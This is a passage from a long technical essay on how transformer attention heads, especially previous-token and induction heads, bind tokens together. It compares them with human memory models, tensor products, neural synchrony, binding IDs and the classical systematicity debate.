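To compare attention heads with CMR, Ji-An and colleagues put 100 common English tokens in random order and gave each language model the list twice. For every head, they measured how strongly a token in the second copy attended to the positions around its first occurrence, up to five places on either side. They then fitted CMR to this curve and called the remaining error the CMR distance. Across 12 models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B, the heads that scored highest for induction had average distances of 0.05 to 0.12. A bell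 curve with the same number of free parameters fit far worse, with a distance of about 1.0. The fitted values of β were high but below one, in a range similar to that for human recall.

Ji-An and colleagues also removed the tenth of heads with the lowest CMR distance and tested the models on ordinary web text. They measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token than the 50th, which reflects how well it uses context. Most models lost more of this advantage than they did when the same number of randomly chosen heads was removed. They caution that other heads may compensate for the removed ones, and that the effect may come from some property of these heads other than their resemblance to human memory.

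For the previous-token head, this evidence is indirect. The CMR distance describes where a head attends, which is little evidence of the form in which B's position stores A. If an earlier head copied A strongly to the next position and faintly to the one after, the curve would be skewed forward whether we called the copy a filled slot or a cue. CMR also fits a head in GPT-2 that attends mostly to the earlier copy of the current token, which isn't usual induction behaviour. Ji-An and colleagues also draw their formal parallel with a Q-composition circuit, which needs no previous-token head. In that circuit, a first-layer head at the second A finds the first A and copies its position, and the induction head uses that position to attend one position later.

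### Later tests of the memory comparison

Later papers apply the comparison to newer models and harder tasks. Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) followed these effects through training in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* and found that removing induction heads weakened the models' tendency to continue a repeated sequence. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) studies the role of induction heads in a task modelled on free recall, and *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) extends the comparison to judgements about the order of events in long texts.

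In *Beyond Semantics*, the most informative follow-up for our question, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested four transformers and three state-space or recurrent models, which compress the text so far into a fixed-size state. In one experiment, a token recurred among random tokens and then appeared once more at the end. All seven models gave extra probability to the tokens that had followed it earlier. Two were Mamba models, which have no attention heads, so behaviour that fits a memory model isn't enough to show that a previous-token head is responsible.

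In another experiment, each prompt contained five three-token episodes, separated by 200 random tokens. The middle token was always A, but the first and last tokens differed from episode to episode. The prompt ended with the first two tokens of one episode, and the model had to supply the third. An ideal previous-token head would have written the same *Wa* at all five target positions, so the model needed information from further back to find the answer. The four transformers usually gave the correct target the highest probability. The other four targets often had smaller peaks, as one would expect if their contexts partly matched the cue.

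A graded context and two separate slots for "one back" and "two back" both predict this interference. With separate slots, a head that adds up the matches would give a partial score when only one slot matched. Bajaj and colleagues also note that the models depended heavily on where in the prompt an episode appeared, whereas human recall shows a more graded preference for neighbouring items.

Removing induction heads made the models worse at both tasks. In 13 of 16 comparisons in the experiment with one recurring token, removing induction heads lowered the average probability of the following tokens more than removing random heads did. The effects were small in absolute terms. The largest was in Llama 3.1 8B, where removing 100 heads cut a probability of roughly 0.001 by about 0.0002.

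### Keys as roles, values as fillers

*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) treats an attention head's keys as roles and its values as fillers. A query specifies a role, the attention weights measure how well each stored role matches it, and the head returns the matching fillers. Dhayalkar presents this as an approximate vector symbolic architecture. Such architectures are related to the tensor product and bind two vectors by combining them into a third of the same length.

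In the two-head circuit, this reading gives each head a different filler. The previous-token head selects its target by position and copies A, so its role is a position and its filler is A. The induction head's key at B's position comes from *Wa* and its value comes from *b*, so its filler is B and its role, "comes after A", includes the first head's filler.

*Attention as Binding* is a conceptual synthesis and reports no experiments. Dhayalkar expects the analogy to hold best when keys are nearly at right angles and attention falls on only a few positions. He proposes tests, such as inserting artificial role–filler pairs into a model and checking whether a probe can recover the filler given the role.

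The analogy is also incomplete because a vector symbolic architecture stores the bound combination of a role and a filler, while an ordinary attention head uses its keys to calculate weights and then outputs an average of the values, with no trace of the keys. An induction head therefore outputs B without the information that B came after A. The analogy is closer for linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. Such a head is equivalent to a matrix that adds up products of values and keys, as Ji-An and colleagues show for CMR. Every attention head has keys and values, so having them can't be enough to make a head a binding device.

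### Two bindings, one position

The circuit involves two associations, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them. The matrix *W* links A to "previous". A and B are linked only because *b* and *Wa* are in the same position's stream, since no matrix or product links them inside the vector.

An example from Smolensky shows how much the shared position matters. He considers the strings ax, bx, ay and by, with "first" and "second" as roles. The vectors for ax and by have the same sum as those for ay and bx, however one represents the individual bindings, because both pairs contain the same four bindings.

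The same holds for a previous-token head. Let A and B now be two possible earlier tokens and X and Y two possible current tokens, with vectors *x* and *y*. If a later head attends equally to a position where X follows A and one where Y follows B, it averages the two streams. The result is the same as for Y after A and X after B:

½(*x* + *Wa*) + ½(*y* + *Wb*) = ½(*y* + *Wa*) + ½(*x* + *Wb*).

The average shows that A and B were previous tokens and that X and Y were current ones, but no later layer can recover from it alone which previous token went with which current one. In the two-token, four-dimensional code used earlier, the vectors for "A A" and "B B" average to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and so do those for "A B" and "B A".

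Contextual roles in Smolensky's full sense would remain distinguishable after the averaging. The product representation of the first pair is *x*⊗*a* + *y*⊗*b*, which differs from *y*⊗*a* + *x*⊗*b* as long as A differs from B and X from Y. So the head's write binds A to "previous" but doesn't, by itself, bind A to B. An induction head can still retrieve the right partner because it takes each key and its value from the same position. If it attends to several positions, it returns a blend of their current tokens.

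Smolensky's example also shows a limit on linear readouts that applies even before any averaging. Suppose the earlier token is "New" or "Los" and the current token is "York" or "Angeles". A linear readout that scores "New York" and "Los Angeles" at 1 and "New Angeles" at 0 must score "Los York" at 2. Apart from the effects of normalisation, an attention head with a fixed query scores keys linearly, so it cannot pick out the two real names from the sum of the two tokens' vectors. A later layer can turn this sum into a code for a pair by using, for example, a neuron with a threshold that fires only when both parts of a particular name are present.

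### What later parts would have to read

Both descriptions include the same vector, *b* + *Wa*, so telling them apart requires evidence about how later parts of the model use it.

If the previous token fills a role, one decoder should be able to recover it whatever the current token is. To test this, a researcher could train the decoder on positions where the current token comes from one half of the vocabulary, then evaluate it on positions where the current token comes from the other half. If the model has a separate code for each pair of previous and current tokens, the decoder should fail on the second set of positions.

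The contextual description, taken as a claim about pairs, predicts features that respond to "York" after "New" but not to either word without the other. Smolensky's four strings suggest a way to measure this: a feature's response to ax, minus its responses to bx and ay, plus its response to by. The result is zero if the feature simply adds separate contributions from the two tokens, and clearly positive if it is tuned to the pair ax. However, a model could store the previous token in a slot early on, and later neurons could build pair features from it. Finding such features in a late layer would therefore not refute the filled-role reading, unless the general decoder had already failed on the output of the previous-token head.

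A successful decoder would not rule out the retrieval-cue version, since the model might use *Wa* only to find B. That version predicts that later heads use *Wa* only in their keys and never pass it on as content. A head that took *Wa* from B's position as a value, and so helped the model answer "which word came before B?", would be evidence against it.

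## The case from synchrony that binding needs temporary tags

On both readings so far, a matrix fixed by training marks A as the earlier token. Another tradition, which began in brain theory, holds that binding needs a temporary tag that two active items share. Its defenders looked for this tag in the timing of neural activity.

The idea goes back to von der Malsburg's *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function* (1981). He traced the difficulties of conventional brain theory to its lack of a way to express relations between active cells, such as that two of them represent parts of the same object. He proposed that synapses, the connections between cells, switch rapidly between conducting and not conducting, depending on how closely the cells' signals correlate in time.

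Shastri and Ajjanagadde (1990), in *From simple associations to systematic reasoning*, used timing in a network to represent sentences and draw inferences from them. In their example, activating the units for John, Mary and a book isn't enough to represent John giving Mary the book, because the same units would be active if Mary gave it to John. If the network also represents Susan buying a car, it may produce a "ghost fact" in which Susan gives John the car.

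For lasting knowledge, a network can have a dedicated unit for each link between a role and its filler. But a listener has to bind the parts of a new sentence immediately. Shastri and Ajjanagadde require new bindings to form within tens of milliseconds, and they assume that synapses cannot change that fast. So the connections in their network stay fixed, and only the timing of the activity changes.

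### One sentence in phases

In this network, each role of "give" and each individual has its own unit. Active units fire in a repeating cycle of about 10 milliseconds, with pulses about 1 millisecond long. A role and its filler fire at the same moment in the cycle, called their phase, and different individuals fire at different moments. John and "giver" might fire at 0 milliseconds, Mary and "recipient" at 3, and the book and "object given" at 6. Any three moments would work, as long as they are far enough apart.

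The network applies rules by passing these phases on. For the rule that a recipient comes to own what she is given, it has a connection from "recipient" to "owner" and another from "object given" to "object owned". A unit that receives pulses starts to fire in the same phase one cycle later, so "owner" starts to fire in step with Mary. A further rule, that owners can sell what they own, works the same way.

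| Moment in each cycle | Filler | Roles at the start | Roles added after one cycle | Roles added after two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | John | giver | none | none |
| 3 ms | Mary | recipient | owner | potential seller |
| 6 ms | the book | object given | object owned | object for sale |

After about 20 milliseconds, the network has inferred that Mary owns the book and that she can sell it. It now holds seven bindings but still needs only three phases, because all the roles of one individual share a phase.

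The limit therefore applies to the number of individuals. A 10-millisecond cycle fits at most ten 1-millisecond pulses, and Shastri and Ajjanagadde estimate a realistic limit of about seven after allowing for noise and drift. They consider this psychologically plausible, since people also seem to lose track beyond about seven individuals.

The basic scheme also allows only one temporary fact for each predicate. If Mary gave John a pen in return, "giver" and "recipient" would each have to fire with both John and Mary, and nothing would show who gave which object to whom. Shastri and Ajjanagadde outline an extension that can hold several facts for each predicate. Shastri (2006) defended synchrony against critics' objections, including this "problem of 2".

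### The argument over role-filler independence

Hummel and Holyoak (1997), in *Distributed Representations of Structure*, presented LISA, a model of how people find and use analogies. LISA represents roles and objects as patterns spread over many units that stand for elements of meaning. In *Relational Reasoning in a Neurally Plausible Cognitive Architecture*, Hummel and Holyoak explain that synchronous firing joins these patterns into propositions. They count LISA's built-in capacity limits in its favour because human reasoning has similar ones. They cite evidence that children become better at handling complex analogies partly because their working memory grows.

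Hummel and Holyoak object to tensor products because multiplying a role by a filler loses role-filler independence. With this property, a filler has the same code in every role, and a role has the same code for every filler. We can see the problem by measuring how similar two bindings are. The dot product of two tensor products is

(*f*⊗*r*)·(*f*′⊗*r*′) = (*f*·*f*′)(*r*·*r*′).

Suppose all the vectors have length one and the vectors for "giver" and "recipient" are at right angles. John as giver then has zero similarity to John as recipient, just as he does to any other recipient. A unit that has learned to respond to the first pattern won't respond to the second.

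Synchrony in effect adds the filler and role vectors, whereas the tensor product multiplies them. When John fires with "giver", the active pattern contains John's units and the giver's units. If he becomes the recipient, his units stay in the pattern. The similarity between the two patterns is *f*·*f*′ + *r*·*r*′, which is 1 out of a possible 2, so anything the network has learned about John applies in either role.

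Hummel and Holyoak cite behavioural experiments by Goldstone and Medin in which shared features added more to the perceived similarity of two patterns when the features filled matching roles than when they filled different ones. Both formulas predict this result, so it doesn't settle the dispute. The formulas differ on whether a shared feature in the wrong role should count at all, but a tensor product can also count such a feature if the role vectors overlap.

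Allowing roles to overlap is also a reply to the main objection. If the vectors for "giver" and "recipient" have a dot product of 0.5, the bindings for John in the two roles also have a dot product of 0.5. Exact unbinding is still possible, as in the four-dimensional example.

A defender of tensor products can also reply to Hummel and Holyoak that the filler's independence lies in the vector *f*, which is the same factor in every product. One unbinding vector for each role recovers it, whatever the filler. McCoy and colleagues have evidence that trained networks combine roles and fillers systematically. They fitted their tensor-product approximation to sentences that included "scientist", but never as the subject, and it also worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. This answers the worry that each pairing needs its own code. But a later process that should respond to John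 in any role must still unbind him first or learn a separate response for each role, whereas with synchrony it needs to do neither.

The previous-token head has this property only in part. Adding *Wa* leaves *b* unchanged, so the current token keeps its code whatever came before it. But the earlier token, A, is coded as *a* at its own position and as *Wa* at the next, and the more cleanly the model separates the two roles, the less *Wa* resembles *a*. An induction head compensates by using one QK matrix to match *a* with *Wa* for every token. If independence only requires the same underlying factor in both roles, the previous-token head has it to the extent that *W* preserves different tokens equally well, but the head doesn't have it if the pattern of activity must also be the same.

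There is also evidence about the other half of the definition, that a role keeps its code whatever fills it. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) trained simple linear classifiers (probes) on the residual streams of three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters to tell whether an entity was the agent or the patient of a verb. Sentences varied in word order and construction, and each test used a pair of entities that the probe had not seen in training. Accuracy was nearly perfect in all three models.

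This should fail if roles and fillers are simply multiplied and the fillers have nothing in common, because the role would then change the vector in a different direction for each filler. But if each filler is *m* + *d*, where *m* is a part they all share, perhaps because they are all people, then its binding is *m*⊗*r* + *d*⊗*r*, and the first term encodes the role independently of the filler. The result is therefore evidence against a separate role code for each filler, but it is compatible with a tensor product whose fillers share a part.

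### How the head's write differs from a phase

A previous-token head links tokens by position, whereas synchrony can link a filler to its role wherever the filler appears. In "John gave Mary a book", an ideal previous-token head copies "John" to "gave", "gave" to "Mary", "Mary" to "a" and "a" to "book". The first of these happens to link the giver to the verb. In "Mary got a book from John", the head copies "Mary" to "got" and doesn't link John to the verb. A synchrony network could represent John as the giver in both sentences by having "John" fire at the same time as "giver".

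*W* is fixed and a phase is not, but that isn't the relevant difference, because roles are also fixed in Shastri and Ajjanagadde's network. "Giver" has a permanent unit there, and only the link between that unit and John is temporary.

A position is the nearest thing to a phase in the transformer. The vectors *b* and *Wa* are paired by being in the same position's stream, much as John and "giver" are paired by firing at the same moment. Separate positions also keep pairs apart, as separate phases do. But any role unit can fire in any individual's phase, while the previous-token head can only write *Wa* at the position right after A. Because "one back" is a fixed relation, the model cannot use it to link an arbitrary pair of items.

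The head is as general as synchrony in what can fill a role. Shastri and Ajjanagadde point out that their scheme needs no wiring between each role and every possible filler, which matters if people have something like a hundred thousand concepts. The head doesn't need such wiring either, since *W* can take any token as its input, but the order of the text determines which token fills the role "one back".

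A phase binding ends when the units stop firing in phase. The head's output normally stays in the residual stream, and later tokens can attend to it while it remains in the model's context. The head's binding is dynamic because the weights don't change, but later tokens can't change what an earlier position holds, whereas an active role in a synchrony network can switch from one filler's phase to another's.

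The previous-token head can hold far more pairs than Shastri and Ajjanagadde's network, which can keep track of about seven individuals. A text of 1,000 tokens has 999 pairs of neighbours, each at its own position. The head's limit appears at retrieval, when a later head blends the contents of similar positions. Its larger capacity makes the previous-token head a poor model of human working memory, at least if Hummel and Holyoak are right about capacity limits, but it doesn't show that the head fails to bind.

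Attention resembles von der Malsburg's rapidly switching synapses more closely than the write does, because an attention pattern temporarily connects two positions. But an ideal previous-token head makes the same connections for every text. An induction head fits better because its connections depend on which tokens match.

### Why rotary angles are not phases

Rotary encoding rotates pairs of query and key coordinates at different speeds, like a bank of oscillators, so it looks like a more literal form of synchrony. The angles affect only the scores between queries and keys, which determine how much the head copies from each position. The vectors it copies are unrotated, so the angles influence what enters the residual stream but are not written there as a tag that later layers could read.

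Each token's angle depends only on its place in the text, so the model cannot bind two distant words by giving them the same angle. For any pair of coordinates, neighbouring tokens always differ by the same angle, whatever the tokens are. A previous-token head works by correcting for that difference, so the items it binds together have different angles.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found something much closer to a reusable tag in language models. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* studies prompts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then ask which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model gives Alice and France one abstract label, called a binding ID, and Bob and Thailand another, then answers by finding the country whose label matches the person's.

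On their account, the model simply adds the label to the item. For the *k*th pair, the streams hold

*f*(name) + *b*(*k*) and *g*(country) + *c*(*k*),

where *f* and *g* give the vectors for the items themselves. The labels *b*(*k*) and *c*(*k*) form a pair but needn't be the same vector, so the model must have learned which ones go together.

Feng and Steinhardt first checked whether the labels were just positions in the text. The models they studied use rotary encoding, so they could change a stored vector's position by changing the angle applied to it. In Meta's 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, they gradually moved the two names until they had swapped places. The answers would have switched if the angles had carried the binding, but the model's predictions hardly changed for the names. They changed slightly for the countries, apparently because the model is biased towards whatever comes later,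 regardless of how it is bound.

They then changed the labels directly. They estimated the difference between the second label and the first by averaging over 500 samples. Adding this difference to the first name and subtracting it from the second should swap the names' labels, and the same operation on the countries should swap theirs. When they swapped only the names' labels or only the countries', accuracy measured against the original pairing fell from at least 99% to 3% or less. The model now paired Alice with Thailand. Swapping both sets restored accuracy to at least 97%, and using random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

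The labels also worked across tasks. In a test with three pairs, where guessing would give 33% accuracy, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels with others. Labels estimated from the original task gave 88%. Labels from a task about fruits gave 80%, those from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, and those from short biographies gave only 47%. Random vectors gave 31%. Most of the labels therefore seem to carry little information about the items they bind, as one would expect of a tag.

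Weighted sums of two labels often worked as labels too, but accuracy fell towards chance when the labels for two pairs were close together. Phases have a similar problem, since two pulses that are too close in time interfere.

Binding IDs still depend on positions to keep each item with its label. If a head averaged the vectors for Alice and Bob, you couldn't tell from the result which label belonged to which name. Averaging loses the pairings that a previous-token head records in the same way.

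Feng and Steinhardt also found a name's binding information at the position right after the name, so they changed the activations at both positions in their experiments. A previous-token head could have copied this information there, but they studied what the residual stream holds, not which heads wrote it. If such heads do copy the labels forward, part of what they write is a temporary tag, even though the relation "one back" isn't one.

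Feng and Steinhardt describe a question-answering task in which the model used a mechanism other than binding IDs. Their interventions worked better in larger models. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. They found that retrieving an item by its order of mention works well near the beginning and end of the context but becomes diffuse and unreliable in the middle. The models also use a lexical mechanism, which finds an item through its partner, and a reflexive mechanism, which points directly to the item. A previous-token write could help the lexical mechanism when the partners are neighbours, since it puts a copy of one partner where the other is stored.

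### Changing a binding

A temporary tag should also allow a binding to change. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) tests this with prompts about boxes. A typical prompt puts a rabbit in Box R, a sock in Box S and a toy in Box T, swaps the contents of R and S, and asks what R contains. The model cannot edit the original mentions. It could write an updated list of contents at the positions after the swap, or, when asked about R, look up its contents under S's label.

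Oh and Demberg compared these possibilities by copying stream vectors from one run of the model into another and seeing how the answer changed. Information about the sock travelled directly from its original mention to the end of the prompt in later layers. Information about the two boxes took a different route and had its effect mainly after the swap instruction. Replacing the vector at the final colon, where the model answers, affected the answer more than replacing the one at the end of the swap sentence. This suggests the model resolves the swap mainly when it answers.

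Oh and Demberg then searched for the attention heads responsible, keeping those whose removal hurt performance. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 heads were enough to reach 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of the same size. One group of these heads, the "dereferencers", seems to select the address, much as a computer program follows a pointer to a value. When they gave these heads an attention pattern from a prompt in which the answer was stored with the other label, the score for "rabbit" rose by 6.79. When they took the pattern from a prompt that differed only in its objects, the score for that prompt's answer rose by 0.26. So the attention pattern carried the address, not the object.

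The most direct test changed the labels inside this group. If the heads match a label in the query with a label in the keys, changing either one should redirect attention to the wrong pair, and if both are changed, the effects should cancel out. The last four columns of the table give the change in the log ratio of attention on the wrong pair to attention on the right pair. Zero means no shift, and the value of 2.66 for Gemma 2 9B means the ratio increased about fourteenfold.

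| Model | Heads in the circuit | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of circuit | Random change | Query label changed | Key labels changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 38 of 672 | 1.00 | 0.89 | −0.28 | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83 of 768 | 1.00 | 0.91 | −0.12 | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | −0.10 | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 |
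| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 |

Only Gemma 2 9B shows the predicted pattern clearly. Even there, changing the query switched the most-attended label in just 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random change. Gemma 3 12B shows the same pattern, but weakly. In the two Llama models, changing the keys redirects attention, but changing the query doesn't, and changing both doesn't cancel the effect. Oh and Demberg conclude that these models carry the binding mainly in their keys. They add that their method estimates labels by averaging and could miss binding information that is nonlinear or spread across several subspaces.

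The task was also narrow, with lettered boxes, single-token objects and usually a single swap. Oh and Demberg selected heads by their effect on the answer, not by whether they attend one position back, so it is unclear whether previous-token heads help attach the labels. But the previous-token write at a box's original mention stays the same after the swap, so the model needs some other mechanism to find the new contents.

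## The classical objection and the requirements it sets

A classicist could grant that the previous-token head marks the earlier token and that a decoder can recover it exactly, and still deny that *b* + *Wa* has A as a part. This objection comes from a 1980s dispute over connectionism, which tries to explain the mind as a network of simple connected units. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thinking requires symbols built from parts, and that networks without such symbols cannot explain why anyone who can think one thing can also think certain related things. Two years later, Fodor and McLaughlin used the argument against Smolensky's tensor products.

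### What makes a system classical

Fodor and Pylyshyn define a classical system by two properties. First, its complex representations have parts that are themselves representations, and the meaning of the whole depends on what the parts mean and how they fit together. Second, its processes depend on this structure.

They illustrate the definition with two machines that infer A from "A and B". Whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on the classical machine's tape, the machine writes P. The expression literally contains the symbol the machine has to write. The same rule works on longer expressions, so "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)" gives "A or B or C". The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A&B" that excites another node labelled "A". Unlike its label, the node has no parts, and changing the labels would not affect how the machine runs.

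Calling *Wa* "the previous token" has no effect on the transformer, so the label does not give *Wa* constituents. Being spread over many dimensions does not by itself give it constituents either, because on Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition, the parts of a distributed pattern are constituents only if they themselves represent something.

The head's other features are compatible with the classical view. A classical system can run many operations at once and needs no central controller or explicitly stated rules, so heads can work in parallel. The role "one back" exists only in the weights, which is also acceptable because classicists define a role as a relation among the parts of an expression and have no reason to look for an extra vector that stands for it. Fodor and Pylyshyn also allow a representation to be about words.

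What they do require is a physical counterpart of the structure. If an expression combines P and Q, some physical relation must build its state from the states for P and Q, and the relation must be the same whatever P and Q are. If *F* gives the physical state for each expression and *G* is the relation, then

*F*[P&Q] = *G*(*F*[P], *F*[Q]).

The rule applies twice in "(A&B)&C", so A&B must combine with C in the same way as A combines with B, or a functionally equivalent one. An ideal previous-token head fits the formula for a single pair, with *G*(*a*, *b*) = *b* + *Wa*. The later dispute was over whether *G* must also leave its two inputs intact.

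### From systematicity to parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that any native speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", a property they call systematicity. Someone who learns a language from a phrase book could lack it, and know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

If sentences have parts, it is easy to explain why someone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". A grammar that combines a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase allows both sentences if "John" and "the girl" count as noun phrases. It also allows "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl". If each sentence were a single unanalysed symbol, understanding one would help with the other no more than understanding "rabbit" helps with "tree".

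Fodor and Pylyshyn apply the same reasoning to thought, including the thought of animals that don't speak. They bet that nobody will find many animals that can learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but cannot learn the reverse. They add that the parts must contribute roughly the same meaning wherever they occur. Idioms are the exception, since knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean does little to help someone understand "kicked the bucket".

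The argument is an inference to the best explanation, and its last step depends on the claim that no other explanation is available. It is also an inference from what a whole mind can do to how that mind must work, so it cannot establish what one attention head does. A language model could be systematic because of other components, and a head could bind perfectly in a model that isn't systematic.

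Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection to representing a sentence as a set of features is more useful for our question. Some connectionists had suggested representing "John loves Mary" with the features John-subject, loves and Mary-object, and using subsets of these features in place of the sentence's parts. But the subset containing John-subject and Mary-object doesn't correspond to any phrase in the sentence.

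Longer sentences can have the same features but different meanings, as "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" do. More specific features, such as one for being the one who loves Mary, would distinguish them, but the system would then need about as many features as the language has sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has roughly as many twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. The features are also unrelated. John-subject and John-object share only some spelling, so nothing explains why a system that has one should have the other.

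The previous-token write avoids this last problem as long as *W* treats tokens alike, because it derives A's code as a previous token from A's ordinary code. But averaging two positions mixes up their pairs, which is a small case of the John-and-Bill confusion.

### Fodor and McLaughlin's argument

Smolensky offered tensor products as a way for networks to have structured representations without becoming classical. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991; first published 1990) reply with a dilemma. If connectionism cannot explain systematicity, it is not an adequate basis for a theory of cognition. If it explains systematicity through processes that respond to constituents, it is at best a way of building a classical system out of network parts. *Systematicity redux* (2009) still presents the challenge in this form.

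Their case against tensor products has three premises, which Aydede (1997), in *Language of Thought*, reconstructs and criticises.

They first stipulate that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if it occurs whenever the other occurs. "A" is a classical constituent of "A&B" because nobody can write "A&B" without writing "A".

They then claim that the constituents of a tensor product representation need not occur when the representation does. The four-dimensional example illustrates this claim. When the two roles overlapped, the stream after "A B" was (0.6, 1, 0.8, 0), which we described as B's own vector, (0, 1, 0, 0), plus a copy of A, (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0). But no group of units holds that copy, and the stream vector is also the sum of (0.5, 0.2, 0, 0) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.8, 0). The four numbers give no reason to prefer one split over the other.

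The third premise is that what does not occur cannot cause anything, so a process cannot respond to constituents that are absent when it runs. It follows that no process can be causally sensitive to the constituents of a tensor product. According to Fodor and McLaughlin, such a vector can at most represent a structure without having it, much as the word "triangle" represents triangles without having three sides. Elsewhere in the paper they seem willing to say that tensor products have constituents "in an extended sense", and Aydede finds them ambivalent on this point.

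Aydede also shows where the argument is weakest. The first premise only defines a term, so the argument depends on the claim that processes can respond to structure only if the parts are explicitly present. Since this isn't a truth of logic, it must be a claim about what the laws of nature allow. Fodor and McLaughlin hardly argue for it beyond implying that there is no other way. Aydede concludes that nobody yet knows whether it is true.

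### Replies from Smolensky and van Gelder

One early connectionist reply was that concepts have constituents because they are made of finer features, so "has a handle" might be part of CUP. Fodor and Pylyshyn, who associate this idea with Smolensky, answer that it confuses definition with containment. A bachelor is an unmarried man, but "unmarried man" is not part of "bachelor". Their answer also applies to the context-cue view of the previous-token head. If "comes after A" is just one more feature of B, then A is no more a constituent of B's vector than "unmarried" is of "bachelor".

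Tensor products were a stronger reply because they have definite fillers, roles and rules of combination. On Smolensky's account, the causal interactions occur among units and connections, while the tensor-product structure explains why the results follow a pattern. In the simple case of the stack, individual activities and weights alone determine what the network does, but the proof that popping is a linear map explains why every filler moves up one place, whatever it is. Guarini's *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* defends this division into levels and argues that it accounts for systematic representations without implementing a classical system.

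Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, maintained that Smolensky's solution still failed in a later version, where the vectors encode classical trees. Tetzlaff (2006), in *Bee-ing There*, also defends the classical side, arguing that connectionism cannot adequately explain systematicity because the constituents of a connectionist representation do not survive as parts of the whole.

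Smolensky's division into levels fits the induction circuit well. The circuit works for any token because *W* and the induction head's QK matrix match across the whole vocabulary. This match explains why the model can repeat any token, but it is not an event in any single run, where the causes are the particular numbers the model multiplies and adds. That is a defect only if we want to explain why the model repeated B on a particular occasion, which requires those numbers.

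In *Compositionality* (1990), the philosopher Tim van Gelder distinguished two ways of combining parts into a whole. In concatenative compositionality, the parts remain intact inside the whole, as letters do in a word. In functional compositionality, reliable, general procedures build the whole and recover the parts, but the whole need not contain them.

Van Gelder argues that connectionist representations can be compositional without being classical, because a representation's constituents can be recoverable from it without being parts of it. Arithmetic provides an example. Let A be 2 and B be 3, and encode a two-letter string by raising 2 to the first letter's number, raising 3 to the second's, and multiplying the results. "AB" becomes 2² × 3³ = 108 and "BA" becomes 2³ × 3² = 72. Factorising either number recovers the letters and their order, but the number does not contain the letters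 as parts.

Aydede accepts the distinction but denies that it separates classical systems from non-classical ones. To him, whether the parts survive is an implementation detail. If a system's representations have a syntax, and its processes respond to that syntax, he counts it as classical even if the parts are only implicit. Given the same successful network, Fodor and McLaughlin would doubt that it responds to structure at all, van Gelder would call it structured but not classical, and Aydede would call it classical. Van Gelder and Aydede could agree on every fact about how the network works, whereas Fodor and McLaughlin's doubt is about what causes its behaviour. Aydede reports that David Chalmers claimed to have built a network that responds to implicit structure, but thinks serious technical difficulties remain.

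Functional compositionality is a realistic standard for the previous-token head, but the model itself must have some way of using A separately from B. Recovering A from B's position with a trained decoder shows that the information is there, but not that the model can use it separately.

### Before and after the addition

Fodor and McLaughlin's second premise was about vectors whose constituents might never have occurred. But a previous-token head computes its output before adding it to the residual stream, so this constituent does occur.

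In a typical program, each head produces a short vector of perhaps 128 numbers. A single multiplication then expands the short vectors of all the heads in the layer and adds them up. Elhage and colleagues show that this is mathematically equivalent to expanding each vector separately and adding the results, but the program may never produce the full-length *Wa* on its own. It does produce a separate short vector that is a compressed image of A and helps cause the new state of the stream.

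This is less than a classicist wants, because on the classical view a constituent must occur whenever the whole does. The short vector occurs before the whole, and the induction head doesn't use it directly but reads the stream in a later layer, after the addition. The short vector is therefore a cause of the whole and not a part of it, and Tetzlaff treats such "causal precursors" as a separate topic. The whole can even occur without the head's output, since researchers often write vectors directly into a model's stream, as Feng and Steinhardt did with their labels.

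Whether the previous token's encoding is a classical constituent after the addition depends on where the head wrote. In the cleanest version of the four-dimensional example, the stream after "A B" was (0, 1, 1, 0), and the last two numbers encoded the previous token. Those numbers are present whenever the whole vector is, so they are a classical constituent even by Fodor and McLaughlin's definition.

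But if a constituent has to be a set of individual units, the rotation of the stream and its weights described earlier would destroy this constituent without changing the model's outputs. This counts against a definition meant to capture what causes behaviour.

A classicist could respond by counting a component of the vector along certain directions as a part. That would concede much of what Smolensky wanted, because exact unbinding picks out such a component. Fodor and Pylyshyn's formula seems to allow this too, since it requires only "some physical relation" between the states for the parts and the state for the whole. But they also say that the expression "A&B" literally contains "A", and the previous token's component is a part only in a more abstract sense.

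The third premise concerned causes. If *q* is the vector that an induction head compares with the key at B's position, the score, leaving aside normalisation, is

*q*·(*b* + *Wa*) = *q*·*b* + *q*·*Wa*.

Removing *Wa* changes the score by exactly the second term, but the same arithmetic works for any way of splitting the vector, including the arbitrary one above, so it doesn't show that *Wa* has its own effect. *Wa* is different because training has shaped the induction head's QK matrix to respond to the images that *W* produces, while no part of the model is tuned to the pieces of an arbitrary split.

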